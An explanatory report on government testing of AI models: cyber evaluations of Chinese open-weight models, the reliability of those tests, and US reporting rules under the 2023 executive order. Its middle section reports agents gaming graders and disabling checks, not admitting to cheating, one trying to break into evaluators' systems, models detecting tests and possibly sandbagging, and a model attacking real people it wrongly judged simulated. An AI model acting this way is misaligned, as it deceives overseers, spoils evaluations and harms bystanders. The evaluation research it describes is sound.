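CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, called it "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic", The Next Web (2026) reported. A few weeks earlier, he had estimated the American lead at six to nine months. CAISI's results support his claim on science questions and mathematics, where GLM-5.2 matched the leading models, but not on PortBench, where it scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5.

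GLM-5.2 trailed the leading models just as clearly in hacking. ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to making it run any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the credit, Opus 4.8 38.1%, GPT-5.5 40.7%, and Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then available only to selected organisations, 57.2%. On capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

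CAISI also tested which hacking requests GLM-5.2 would refuse. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating a bad motive. CAISI adds that these tests show only how easily somebody can misuse the model through prompts. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

GLM-5.3 followed on 14 August 2026, and Z.ai released its weights two weeks later. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. In their own tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

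The fullest published figures come from Japan's AI Safety Institute, which tested GLM-5.3 on the same 41 flaws and reported on 30 October. In the first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below the older GLM-5.2. The testers found in the logs that the model had never submitted anything for grading in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings for how the test software handled the model's reasoning and ran it again. GLM-5.3 then averaged 8.34 points, compared with 5.22 for Opus 4.8 and 3.37 for GLM-5.2, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

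Z.ai had claimed about 8.70 points, which roughly agrees with the Japanese institute's result. CAISI's figure was about 9.8, but it counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute made only one. In seven of the Japanese institute's tasks, GLM-5.3 ran code of its choice, which GLM-5.2 never did.

Four weeks earlier, the same institute had reported that advanced attack skills had spread to open-weight models to a limited extent. That was a fair conclusion from its tests of GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.3's weights had already been public for about a month when the report came out.

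A score of 8.34 is 52% of the maximum, close to the 57% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview dates from April, so on this one benchmark the lag looks more like four months than Epoch AI's six or seven. The comparison is rough because the two institutes used different setups. It also covers only known flaws in one piece of software, which the testers ran outside the browser and without its other defences. GLM-5.3's training data may have included published analyses of some of the flaws.

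The same model ranked differently on other tests. *GLM-5.3*, a post in the AI newsletter Interconnects, placed it roughly at the frontier on agentic coding benchmarks, based on the scores available at its launch.

### Safety testing or trade rivalry?

One objection to the American reports is that they serve competition with China as much as safety. Critics can cite the government's own words. With the results of the first DeepSeek evaluation, NIST published a statement by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who said it was clear from the report "that American AI dominates". NIST's task list for the institute also includes items on foreign adoption and international competition.

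Some of the measurements fit that purpose better than a safety one. In its Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation, CAISI found that Kimi had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1. It also found that the model's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. A company choosing a model might well want to know this, but it has no bearing on whether the model can help someone break into a network.

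CAISI's published methods are evidence against a narrower accusation, that it rigged the scores. For V4 Pro, CAISI fixed its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. It gave all the models the same token budgets and agent software, and used DeepSeek's recommended settings. For GLM-5.2, it used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics questions, without which the scores would have been 5–10% lower. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers, so a poor connection or an altered online version could not affect the results.

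CAISI has also published findings that reflect well on the Chinese models. V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks in the cost comparison, although NIST had criticized DeepSeek on cost, among other things, in 2025. CAISI also tried public hijacking attacks, which plant hidden instructions in the emails and documents that an agent reads, and none worked on GLM-5.2. The British institute, whose government has less at stake in the contest, found that GLM-5.2 was the same four months behind on short cyber tasks.

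A sceptic could still question some of CAISI's choices. One chart in the V4 Pro report compares DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks with only those CAISI benchmarks on which V4 Pro fell behind, which makes the contrast look starker than it does in the full table. The price comparison covers only GPT-5.4 mini, the one American model that met CAISI's conditions on performance and price. Nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench. The capability tests also used versions of the leading American models with some safeguards switched off. That is the right way to measure what a model can do, but the public can't use those versions.

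On balance the scores look sound, and politics mostly affects the choice of what to test and how to announce the results. That choice has a drawback for safety. Reporting a lag in months suits a story about a race, but a hospital with an unpatched network needs to know what an attacker can do to it today. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the danger in terms of what the models can do. It calls advanced Chinese systems a serious and growing threat to American national security, and counts at least seven Chinese developers whose open-weight systems have formidable capabilities in areas such as coding and reasoning.

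### The British results

The UK institute's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 pooled results from its tests of leading models since 2023, mostly without naming the models. The best models could complete about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from roughly one in ten in early 2024. In 2025 the institute tested the first model to complete an expert-level cyber task.

The next jump, in April 2026, was larger. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the biggest gains in cyber capability that UK AISI had seen since it began testing. These gains matter most on the institute's long simulated attacks. In the best known, "The Last Ones", an attacker must work through a corporate network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

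UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's newest model at the time, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. By July 2026, four publicly released closed-weight models had finished all 32 steps at least once, and the two best had done so in six and seven of their ten attempts.

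Kimi K3 also finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Even a low rate would be useful to an attacker, because each attempt costs little. UK AISI put the price of one long run at about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. But a real network might not allow so many attempts. The simulated one has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders made sure there was a way through. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own, once someone had given it network access and directed it to attack.

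Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, running code of its choice, which is often the stage that matters most to an attacker. The leading models reached that stage in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

The trends report found that models had overtaken human specialists on some written work in chemistry and biology. The best models were up to 90% better than PhD-level experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. People without expertise were nearly five times as likely to write a workable plan for recovering a virus with a model's help as with only the internet. These results concern advice and plans, and they are in some tension with Active Site's laboratory study, which found no clear uplift.

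The institute has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested, but doing so is getting harder. Its experts needed ten minutes to find a general way around one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. The safeguards of open-weight models were much easier to get around. V4 Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, but it usually complied when the testers asked again.

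### What developers did after the tests

The clearest effect of the tests has been that developers fixed weaknesses the institutes found. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. By combining them with a hijacking attack, an intruder could take control of a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of these led to changes. Anthropic described similar work that month, including an attack method that led it to restructure part of its safeguards. Both companies had good reason to present the cooperation as a success, but their accounts are specific about what changed.

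Limits on who can use a model are harder to credit to the institutes. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano and colleagues say the company itself decided to limit access, based on how quickly it expected such abilities to spread.

Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing the GLM-5.3 weights was also voluntary. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it needed time to test and strengthen its controls. Z.ai did this work with security partners it chose itself, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. CAISI's assessment appeared about three weeks after the weights were released.

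Kimi K3 is the only Chinese model about which the institutes published a warning before its weights were due. On 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for releasing the weights, they reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. There is no public record that Moonshot changed anything in response, or that the developers of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 did. The weights of those two models were already out, and a developer can't repair or withdraw copies that people already have.

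For such models, a test is more useful to network defenders. The UK institute describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without the safeguards. Japan's institute suggests that companies use its results when deciding which flaws to patch first. A security team would check which weakness the model had exploited, whether the company runs the affected version and whether outsiders can reach it. 日本時事新聞 notes that the institute has not yet tested whether this leads to better decisions.

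## How far can the test results be trusted?

Models sometimes get their scores without doing the task, so a published score can mislead a company that uses it to decide what to patch. Scores can also be too low because the testers ran short of time or set something up badly. In tests of behaviour, a model may act differently once it recognises the test.

### Agents that cheat

In CVE-Bench, one of the US institute's cyber benchmarks, an agent has to attack a server through a particular known flaw. Some agents instead overwhelmed the server until it crashed, and the grading software counted the crash as a success. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post on CAISI's research blog, Hamin and Edelman call this "grader gaming". They also describe "solution contamination", where the agent finds the answer instead of working it out. CAISI had language models search the logs of its past evaluations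 for both.

| Benchmark | What some agents did | Share of logs with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | searched the internet for walkthroughs or the hidden text | 0.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | looked up or installed a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | disabled checks so that the code would pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

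These shares are lower bounds. Even so, a few tenths of a point hardly matter next to the 33-point gap between DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-5 on Cybench. The 4.8% share is more serious because it could reverse the ranking of two closely matched models in favour of the one that cheats more.

CAISI's *Background*, part of the same write-up, defines cheating as any solution that defeats the purpose of the test, whether or not the agent broke a stated rule or could have known better. The term therefore implies nothing about the agent's motive.

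CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how staff tuned the search. They started with reviewer models that flagged too much, such as every internet search or every success that differed from the intended solution. People checked the flags and refined the models' instructions. The reviewers became much more reliable once staff gave them the official solutions.

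CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. In cyber tests, agents may still install software packages and visit approved sites, because results could understate what a model can do in realistic conditions if all internet access were banned. CAISI also rewrote some ambiguous rules. The old CVE-Bench instructions barred agents from looking up more information about the flaw, which could be read as banning them from downloading the target's source code, as human researchers often do. The new instructions allow the download and state that crashing the server in another way counts as a failure.

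The search also showed that CAISI had been running SWE-Bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation gave no clear instruction on this, so two honestly reported scores may come from tests run under different conditions.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts attempts to cheat as well as successes. The institute used an automated monitor to check the logs of cyber tests on five models, which CyberScoop lists as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. All five tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 tried in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute's staff also read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. To the best of their knowledge, no undetected cheating has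 inflated a published result, but they can't rule it out.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took the action anyway.

One task was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake. The model working on it ran code on an outside service and tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems from there, which set off a security alert.

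It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more. UK AISI saw no such trend and thinks training methods matter a great deal, but it looked at only five models from two companies. CAISI cites an experiment by researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more often on benchmark tasks altered to be impossible.

Cheating can also leave a tester with no usable result. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In June it found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t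 measure it* reported. Leaving those runs out discarded some of the most informative tasks and made the estimate too uncertain to use. METR did not consider any of the numbers robust.

### Models that recognise a test

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model follows the goals its developers intended, often by giving it a chance to misbehave. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), UK AISI reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one such test. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the announcement, concludes that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

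The 96% figure should be read with care, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may dismiss the idea, and may consider it just as often in ordinary use. It matters more whether the suspicion changes what the model does.

Anthropic's own audits partly show how far test results can be trusted. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that the company examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity as well as its words. In 43% of the audit transcripts, Anthropic linked signs that the model was treating the situation as a test to a specific choice the model made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema complains, fairly, that Anthropic gives little idea of whether this made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

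A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to a task with a tempting shortcut, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 then took the shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice spent only a couple of days on this, tested one task, and calls the result very tentative. But Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, had similarly described models doing more covert harm when researchers suppressed their awareness of a test, and less when researchers increased it.

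Capability results are less affected when a model recognises that it is being tested. A model that can't write a working attack still can't do so after recognising the test, so a genuine success is just as strong evidence of capability. A behaviour test measures what a model chooses to do, and recognising the test gives it an obvious reason to choose differently. Good behaviour in a test that the model has recognised is therefore only weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

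Capability results become doubtful too if a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. O’Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, warns that some models could recognize a test and underperform to appear less dangerous. A low score might then reflect weakness or concealment, though a high score would still show capability. The British institute, AISI, has run an exercise to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging, according to its blog.

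Believing that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's cyber tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or suppliers they trust. Its targets were real people who had no part in the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that wrongly concludes during a test that its victims aren't real could make the same mistake outside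 one.

The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, copied the tools and request patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and had another language model play the user. They showed models pairs of transcripts, one from this imitation and one from real work by the institute's staff, and asked which was the test. On everyday tasks, the most accurate model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But models could still pick out the tests that mattered most, which gave them a chance to sabotage safety research.

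Realistic details may not stop models from suspecting a test, because models probably don't do much work of this kind yet and the task itself is a clue. Souly and colleagues add that if models met the same tasks in real use, they would probably be just as suspicious, so the test would still be a fair guide to their behaviour.

Some clues come from the test equipment. In an April 2026 experiment, UK AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still named the institute and inferred the identity of a human operator.

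A model may detect a test even if its output never mentions one. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) applied probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to Llama-3.3-70B and could separate test prompts from real ones. Testers need access to a model's internals to use this method, and they sometimes get less than that. Souly and colleagues, for example, could not read GPT-5's full written reasoning.

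### Leaked questions and exhausted benchmarks

Keeping answers out of training data doesn't help if an agent can look them up during the test. CAISI says Scale AI caught models doing this, and that their performance fell by about 15% when Scale blocked their access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. Users of SWE-Bench Verified found agents searching a project's version history for information about later versions of the code. Testers can delete such files and block such sites once they know about them.

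A benchmark can also become too easy. In June 2026, METR gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5, hoping to find out quickly what the model could not do. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved. It still made mistakes, but METR could not estimate an upper limit on its abilities without writing more hard tasks. A high score on a benchmark that has become too easy shows only the minimum a model can do. UK AISI's best-known simulated attack is also becoming too easy, now that several models have finished it.

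Testers can fill the gap with other evidence. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on background knowledge and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. This is sensible, but it makes an outside check depend more on the company. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary, although METR drafted it and approved the final text.

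### Short testing windows

METR had ten working days to test Mythos 5.1. That is plenty of time to run a question set, but not much to write new tasks, improve elicitation and check long logs for cheating. UK AISI warns that faster release cycles may leave outside testers too little time for the checks needed for a high-confidence result.

Testers may also have to work on an unfinished model. METR's summary of its conclusions about Mythos 5.2 appeared on 9 November 2026, but the conclusions date from 23 September and concern an early snapshot. METR referred readers to a newer assessment based on much more internal information. If a developer keeps training a model after the tests, a reassuring result may not apply to the released version.

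UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running tests where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are already good enough. This saves computing time, but people still have to read the results.

### Averages that hide unreliable performance

Two agents can each average 70% on ten tasks in different ways. Agent A might always solve the same seven tasks and fail the other three, while Agent B might have a 70% chance of solving each task on each attempt.

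| In five runs of each task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 70% | 70% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 7 | almost always all 10 |
| Tasks solved every time | 7 | about 1.7 on average |

A company might prefer A because it can find out which three tasks to leave to people, but an attacker who can easily retry should prefer B.

In their comment on AI 800-2, researchers at Princeton University ask NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. They ran each task five times on 14 models and found that the same agent often succeeded on one run and failed on the next. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could also make an agent fail. Most agents could not predict which tasks they would get wrong. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings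 preliminary because they used only a few benchmarks.

An average also counts every failure the same, whether an agent returned a file in the wrong format or deleted a database. The Princeton team therefore wants testers to report worst cases and how severe the failures are. In the logs of a customer-service benchmark, the team found that the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which did not show up in the final scores. Mistakes in the benchmark can distort these measures too. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident and correct will look overconfident.

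### Why a success proves more than a failure

If an agent completes a task without cheating, it can do the task, at least in those conditions. A failure could mean that the model lacks the ability, or that it refused, ran out of tokens, was given poor instructions, was unlucky or deliberately underperformed. Sometimes the test software is at fault, as in the Japanese institute's first run of GLM-5.3.

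Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability passes the test 60% of the time, because elicitation is imperfect. A model without it passes 2% of the time, by cheating unnoticed. By Bayes' rule,

P(able, given a pass) = (0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 97%

P(able, given a failure) = (0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 29%

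A model that passes almost certainly has the ability, but one that fails still has a substantial chance of having it. If better elicitation lets models with the ability pass 90% of the time, that chance drops to about 9%. Undetected cheating makes a pass less reliable. If 20% of models without the ability pass, a model that passes is only 75% likely to have it.

Rare misbehaviour is particularly hard to rule out. If a model behaves well in all of n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour is

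1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model causes no incidents in 300 test runs, its true incident rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 incidents in a million uses. That calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in the test. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but they describe this as only initial evidence about the newest, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. A model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that nobody would catch it.

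A tester who uses a model's failure on a test as evidence of safety therefore has to argue that the test would have detected the ability if the model had it. UK AISI has published a template for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The argument in this template is based on showing that a model lacks offensive cyber abilities.

### The case for testing anyway

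Without outside tests, governments would again have to rely on developers' own tests, which have many of the same weaknesses. An institute can at least read the logs, correct its mistakes and tell other testers about them, as CAISI and UK AISI have done when models cheated on tests.

The asymmetry also matters less when the aim is to find problems. A successful attack on a model's safeguards shows that they have a weakness, even if the testers missed others. OpenAI could fix the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent without knowing whether the search was complete. Comparisons between models are also safer than absolute claims if the testers use the same setup for all of them, although one setup may suit some models better than others.

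NIST says automated benchmarks can't meet every aim of an evaluation, but considers them particularly useful when time, expertise or resources are short.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release is still necessary but can no longer be the main means of control. It recommends putting more weight on staged releases, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. This works well for models that run on a developer's own servers, where the developer can watch for problems and withdraw access. It works much less well for open-weight models, because testing before release is the last chance to find a problem while the developer can still keep the weights private.

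## What did developers have to report under the 2023 executive order?

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, directed the commerce secretary to make companies report their plans for training the most powerful models, how they protected those models, and what their safety tests had found. This gave the US government a legal means of finding out about frontier models early, from January 2024 to January 2025. Companies had to file these reports but did not need the government's permission to train or release a model.

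### Who had to report, and on what

The duty applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defined these as models that had at least tens of billions of parameters, were trained on broad data, worked across many contexts, and performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyber-attacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with these abilities met the definition even if it had safeguards to stop the public from using them.

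The companies had to keep the government informed about three subjects:

- their current and planned training of such models, including how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, which are the numerical parameters of a trained model, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response

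A separate duty covered large computing clusters, which are groups of linked machines that can train a model together. Any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed one had to report its location and total computing power.

NIST had 270 days to write guidance on red-team tests. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use software to influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. A company that had run no such tests had no results to report, so during this period the government would learn less from developers that were less careful.

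The definition was also awkward to apply, because a company had to report its training plans before it could train and test the model to learn whether it was dangerous. Biden therefore set numerical thresholds that would apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own.

| What the threshold covers | Threshold |
|---|---|
| models in general | more than 10^26 operations in training |
| models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | more than 10^23 operations in training |
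| computing clusters | a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second |

The reports went to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is best known for export controls but also surveys industries that matter to defence. The US institute, in another part of the department, worked on testing guidance and had no power to collect reports. The department had created the institute under powers that predated the order, according to *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

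### Working out which models were over the line

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce the model's prediction. It then does about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

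| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | about a third |
| 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10^26 | just over |
| 1 trillion, of which 50 billion work on each token | 17 trillion | 5.1 × 10^24 | about a twentieth |

The model in the last row is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The formula includes only those parameters, so a very large model can be well below the threshold.

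The second model is so close to the threshold that whether it exceeds it depends on how operations are counted. Chips usually do a multiplication and the following addition in one step. In its later proposal, BIS specified that this step counts as two operations. A company that counted it as one would have calculated a total of 5.1 × 10^25 and concluded that it had nothing to report.

The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens of sequence data would just exceed it. That model would be too small to count as a dual-use foundation model under the order's definition, but the interim thresholds applied to "any model" above them.

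The cluster threshold was high for its time. Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so a cluster would have needed roughly 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. At full speed, such a cluster would have performed 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Real training runs use only part of a cluster's capacity, and at 40% of full speed the same run would take about 29 days.

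### What a compute threshold misses

Training compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do. Better data and training methods can make a model more capable without adding operations, so a fixed threshold covers fewer of the dangerous models as methods improve. The best of the elicitation techniques described earlier can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. With them, the 400-billion-parameter model in the table could perform like one trained with 1.8 × 10^26 to 7.2 × 10^26 operations, well over the threshold, but its developer would still have had no duty to report it.

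Adapted models are another gap in the reporting requirements. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it further on hacking might use a tiny fraction of the original compute. The order refers to the compute used to train a model, which suggests that the original developer's share counts too. The rule BIS later proposed refers instead to a single training run. If a company spent 8 × 10^25 operations on a model's main training and another 4 × 10^25 on later refinement, the model would exceed the order's threshold, but under the proposed rule the company could argue that it had made two runs, both below the threshold.

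The proposed rule would not have covered most foreign developers. It applied to American citizens and permanent residents, organisations set up under American law, and anyone located in the United States, so DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai would not have had to report a model they trained in China. To close part of this gap, Biden ordered a separate rule, under a different statute, that would make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. The Commerce Department proposed that rule in January 2024 but never finished it, according to ARI.

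In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, to the use of computing thresholds. But compute was probably the best measure available for a duty to give early notice. A company knows roughly how much computing it will buy before it starts training, and an official can check the figure. A capability threshold would be closer to the actual worry, but it can't trigger a report on a model that nobody has trained yet. Compute would have been a poor way to decide which models were safe, but Biden did not use it to make that decision.

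### The first survey

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The same day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in a public discussion that companies would have to share safety data "every time they train a new large language model". The order was narrower and covered only models above the thresholds.

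Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* that by July 2024 the Commerce Department had published no details of the reporting requirements beyond the order itself and a few official statements.

Few finished models probably met the reporting threshold. In September 2024 BIS estimated that the 10^26 threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use", and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. So the first answers presumably covered plans and security more than tests of models above the threshold.

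### The rule that BIS proposed

The order called for information "on an ongoing basis", so a single survey could not satisfy it. BIS announced a permanent system on 9 September 2024, published it in the Federal Register (2024) two days later, and took comments until 11 October.

Under the proposal, a company would email BIS every quarter if it was carrying out, or planned within six months, a training run or cluster above the thresholds. If the developer of the trillion-parameter model wanted to start training in September, it would have to notify BIS by 15 April, because that quarter's notice covered plans up to 15 October. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. If BIS found the notice or the answers incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit. It would have seven days to answer any follow-up questions, though it could ask for more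 time on those. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

The questions had to cover the order's three subjects and a fourth, "other information" about safety, reliability or risks to national security. BIS listed the fourth among the order's requirements, but the order contains only the first three. The addition would have let BIS ask about almost anything related to a model's safety.

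BIS kept the general threshold of 10^26 and left biological models to a separate survey. It raised the minimum link speed in the cluster definition from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some clusters. But it also dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre, so a company could not have avoided reporting by spreading a cluster over several sites if the links between them were fast enough.

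The Institute for Law & AI compared the proposed rule with companies' voluntary commitments to the White House. The commitments let companies decide what to share and when. Under the proposed rule, BIS would choose the questions, and a company that failed to comply could face civil and criminal penalties.

Some supporters thought the rule was too weak. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, asked BIS in its comment *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* to make companies report unforeseen behaviour within a week of discovering it. Under quarterly reporting, a company that noticed something alarming in late April might not have to report it until July.

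### Did the Defense Production Act allow this?

An executive order can't create a new duty for companies, so Biden needed a statute, and he chose the Defense Production Act. Congress passed it in 1950 to direct industry towards the needs of the Korean War. Its best-known powers let the government put its own orders ahead of private customers' orders. Section 705, a more modest power, lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. This expressly includes information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

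BIS has completed more than 60 industry surveys since 1986, but Bullock and colleagues found that the last one on AI dated from 1994. Nobody seriously doubted that the government could survey weapons suppliers, but people disputed whether the same power covered standing reports on a technology that companies sell mostly to civilians.

Supporters could point first to the Act's broad wording. It lets the president collect whatever information is necessary or appropriate "in his discretion", and Bullock and colleagues note that this requires no national emergency. The Act's definition of national defence also includes homeland security and protecting critical infrastructure such as power grids. Some critics argued that the Act exists to promote production and can't support safety rules. Bullock and colleagues reply that testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as machining is.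 They cite a BIS survey of suppliers for the C-17 military transport aircraft that included more than ten pages on physical and cyber security.

The Commerce Department also argued that the government needs these reports because makers of military vehicles, signals equipment and security software already build AI into their products. To rely on those products, the government has to know which models will be available, whether they behave predictably and whether an enemy could manipulate them. It also needs the results of tests for dangerous abilities so that it can prepare the defence industry for adversaries who use the models themselves.

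*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), written for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argues against using the Defense Production Act to require these reports. Mehra reads section 705 as serving the rest of the Act, so the government may collect information only if it helps to secure goods and services that defence needs. Mehra argues that AI was not in short supply, and that red-team results and details of model weights would be more useful for designing future regulation than for getting anything produced. Mehra also cites the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find a power of great economic or political significance in broad statutory language.

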